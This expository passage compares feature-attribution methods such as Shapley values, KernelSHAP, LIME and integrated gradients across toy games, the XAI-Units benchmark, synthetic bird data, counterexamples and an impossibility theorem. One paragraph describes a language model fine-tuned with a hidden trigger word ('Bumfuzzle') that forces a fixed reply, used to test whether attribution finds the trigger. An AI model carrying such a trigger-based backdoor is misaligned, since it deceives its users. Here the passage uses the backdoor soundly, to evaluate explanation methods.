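- Random baseline: the missing features take their values from a randomly chosen example, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional expectation: v(S) is the average output over examples that share the values of the features in S.

One of their examples is a model with two inputs, x and y, that outputs y² and ignores x. In the data, the points (1, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common and (5, 5) is very rare. The table below shows explanations of the output for (5, 5), with (1, 1) as the fixed baseline.

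| Method | Neither known | x known | y known | Both known | Shapley value of x | Shapley value of y | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Random baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 | −22.5 |

With conditional expectations, x gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Knowing that x = 5 reveals that y = 5 too, so the expected output rises to 25. This redundancy also makes the pair effect strongly negative.

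The Shapley axioms apply to the set function v and hold in all three rows, although x is a dummy player only in the first two. The uniqueness theorem guarantees one set of attributions for each set function, but a single model and input can have many set functions.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model was linear and used only three of ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. The method was also very sensitive to noise. Adding a tiny amount to the data was enough to make each patient's value for every feature unique, so any one feature identified the patient and all ten got equal scores.

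They prefer fixed baselines and prove that the resulting method is the only one that satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. Someone still has to choose the baseline, but this can be an advantage. For example, when explaining a refused loan, one can set the baseline's age to the applicant's own, so that the explanation attributes none of the refusal to age, which the applicant cannot change.

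The choice of replacement would also matter in the non-cooperation game if the game came from a model. For example, a fraud detector with 11 warning signs might follow the game's quadratic part at p = 0.1. If a missing sign counts as absent, Shapley-Taylor, k-SII, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf all give each sign 1 and each pair −0.1. If missing signs instead take random values, each present with probability 1/2, the pair effect falls to a quarter of its size because a missing sign is still present half the time. The first three indices then give each sign 0.25 and each pair −0.025. Both sets of scores are correct for their own set function, even though the detector and the customer are the same.

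### Networks with known mechanisms

A test closer to practice uses a real neural network whose behavior the tester already knows. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a collection of these tests and compared them to software unit tests, each of which checks one small behavior. They set the weights of several small networks by hand so that each has a single known mechanism, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a logical AND. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each on the same tasks.

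All the attribution methods did well on the weighted sum. A harder test has ten ordinary features and ten "cancellation" features that can switch them off. Lee and colleagues motivate this test with the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of death: a normal temperature is usually reassuring, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the expected ones.

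| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input × gradient use the network's slopes or the signals passing through its layers. In the handcrafted network, a cancellation sets the relevant slopes to zero, so these three methods assign zero attribution to both features. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which makes the problem less severe.

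Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so the large gap between them probably comes from estimation error. With 20 features there are over a million coalitions, and KernelSHAP seems to have sampled too few of them. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's error to its linear formula, which cannot represent a cancellation. But with all coalitions and the right weights, the best linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values, however nonlinear the model is. The result is useful to someone who runs the software with the same settings, but it is not evidence against Shapley values.

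Even exact Shapley values could not reach an error of zero here, because the expected scores come from only one order of removing the features. Suppose one feature raises the output by 1 and a second feature cancels this completely. Lee and colleagues remove the cancellation feature first and the ordinary feature second, which gives expected scores of −1 and 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives −0.5 and 0.5.

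In their test for interactions, a binary feature determines which of two weights the model applies to an ordinary feature. This test uses the opposite order, so the ordinary feature goes first. Complete cancellation is a special case in which the second weight is zero, and the test's rule would then give both features an expected score of 0.

| Scores for a complete cancellation | Ordinary feature | Cancellation feature |
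|---|---|---|
| Expected by the conflict test's rule | 1 | −1 |
| Expected by the interaction test's rule | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope-based methods, handcrafted network | 0 | 0 |

The choice of order helps explain why the rankings differ. On the handcrafted interaction network, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have an error of 0.000, and Shapley value sampling has an error of 0.073. Complete knowledge of a network's mechanism does not determine how to divide a joint effect between two features, and the same disagreement arises here as in the toy games.

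The expected scores assume that the network has learned the intended rule. On the conflict task, the trained networks' predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160, so part of the attribution error may come from the networks rather than the attribution method.

The tests are more convincing when the expected answer is indisputable. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. But DeepLIFT gave them large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to the popular Captum library, which applied a normalization step in the wrong place. When they used the class scores before conversion to probabilities and applied the normalization there, as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error fell to 0.000. The non-cooperation game could not have revealed this fault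 because it has no network and no irrelevant player.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed one-word reply whenever the prompt contained "Bumfuzzle". A good attribution method should give that word most of the credit. They scored each method by the credit it gave the trigger word relative to the positive credit it gave all other words. In a version trained to respond especially reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. In a version that kept more of its general abilities, no method scored above 0.08.

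### Removing one part at a time

Another way to get a reference answer is to measure it on the trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this with computer-generated birds that have six parts, such as a beak, a tail and wings. The importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the bird without that part. The original bird dataset includes training images with missing parts, so that the model is familiar with such images. Otherwise, an odd reaction to an unfamiliar image could look like the effect of the missing part.

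The reference answer describes what the model does, whether or not its output is correct, so the model doesn't need to be accurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the idea to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds and to time series that trace their outlines. They also built a tabular task with three features. The table below shows how closely each method's scores matched the reference, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means they did not test the method.

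| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method did well on all the tasks it was tested on, and the ranking also depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest match on silhouettes, but it best separated important from unimportant areas, scoring 0.932 where random guessing scores 0.5. Integrated gradients scored 0.510. LIME divides the image into segments and gives little credit to the background, which helps on this second measure even when it credits the wrong part of the bird.

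The near-perfect result for gradients on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the reference answer is almost a gradient itself. For this task, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one of 100 small steps, rather than removing it, and record the change in the output. This is close to what a gradient measures, which is the rate at which the output changes for very small steps. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients compare the input with a distant baseline of zero, and the test counts this difference in method as an error.

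A removal test gives no credit to a part that another part can replace. In the non-cooperation game, removing one person from the full team would give a reference score of 0 at p = 0.1 and −1 at p = 0.2, so Faith-Shap's 0.955 would fail the test.

### Counterexamples

A single game is enough to refute a claim about all games. For example, Shapley-Taylor satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, but its score of 0.1 at p = 0.1 shows that these axioms don't guarantee a negative score for two people who quarrel. Passing a test is much weaker evidence, because a method can be right about one game and wrong about many others. Faith-Shap's success with 11 people did not guarantee success with five. A pass is informative only to the extent that a faulty method would probably have failed the same test.

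*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses counterexamples to argue against Shapley values themselves. It starts from sufficient sets of features, which guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

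One of their functions has four binary features and outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four ones, the output is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees this output, and changing any one of them to 0 would change it. The fourth feature is irrelevant by their definition, since it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. But with uniform random values for missing features, it has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

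When no features are known, the average output is 3/16. Learning that the fourth feature is 1 doubles this to 3/8, because an output of 1 is impossible without it. The fourth feature also raises the average output when one or two of the other features are known to be 1, but not when all three are. Averaging these gains gives 0.17.

This example refutes the claim that Shapley values rank features by their relevance in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Someone who used the scores to find which features the prediction depends on would look at the wrong one first. However, the Shapley value correctly describes how the average output changes as one learns the features in random order, so the example counts against the method only if the user wants to know which features are relevant.

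Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upward. They also show that many functions have related problems. For one of these, an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, their lower bound for n features is roughly 2^(2^(n−1)) of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions. With four features, that is about 250 of 65,536 functions, and the share shrinks rapidly as n grows. They describe their bounds as loose, so the problem may be far more common. The proof does not establish how often it occurs in trained models.

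### What a score reveals about a model

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result about the last step, in which a user draws a conclusion from the scores. They consider questions about what would happen if one feature changed, such as whether a higher income would make a loan more likely, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

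Suppose a model has one feature, whose value t is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. One possible model outputs t. Another outputs 4t up to t = 0.5 and 3 − 2t after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any method whose scores add up to the difference in output gives the feature a score of 1. But a small increase from the applicant's value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score cannot show whether the applicant should raise or lower the feature. Scoring pairs of features would not help, since there is only one feature.

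The theorem generalizes this example. It has three conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is also linear, which here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The Shapley-based method SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements.
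- The feature can vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the interval that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either of the two behaviors in question near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the scores to decide between any two behaviors near the input, such as rising and falling. It states that the rule's worst-case probability of recognizing a rising model plus its worst-case probability of recognizing a falling one cannot exceed 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves. The proof constructs a model with any desired behavior near the input and any desired score by adjusting the model's outputs far from the input.

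The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that scores are useless for a particular network. If the model is known to be linear, for instance, the scores do reveal its behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

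They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether it matters. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

This is a serious problem for some existing uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The scores alone cannot justify that conclusion, though the theorem does not prove it wrong.

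The non-cooperation game cannot test for this weakness because its players are either present or absent. There is no interval around a current value, so the theorem's second condition fails. A method could predict the payoffs of all 2,048 teams almost perfectly and still be useless for deciding whether to raise a credit score by ten points.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, one can change them many times and record the output each time. If the output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 evaluations detect a meaningful effect with over 90% probability and never raise a false alarm. Other questions need far fewer evaluations. For example, an investigator who learns that three of a fraud detector's 11 warning signs were recording errors can run the detector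 once without them.
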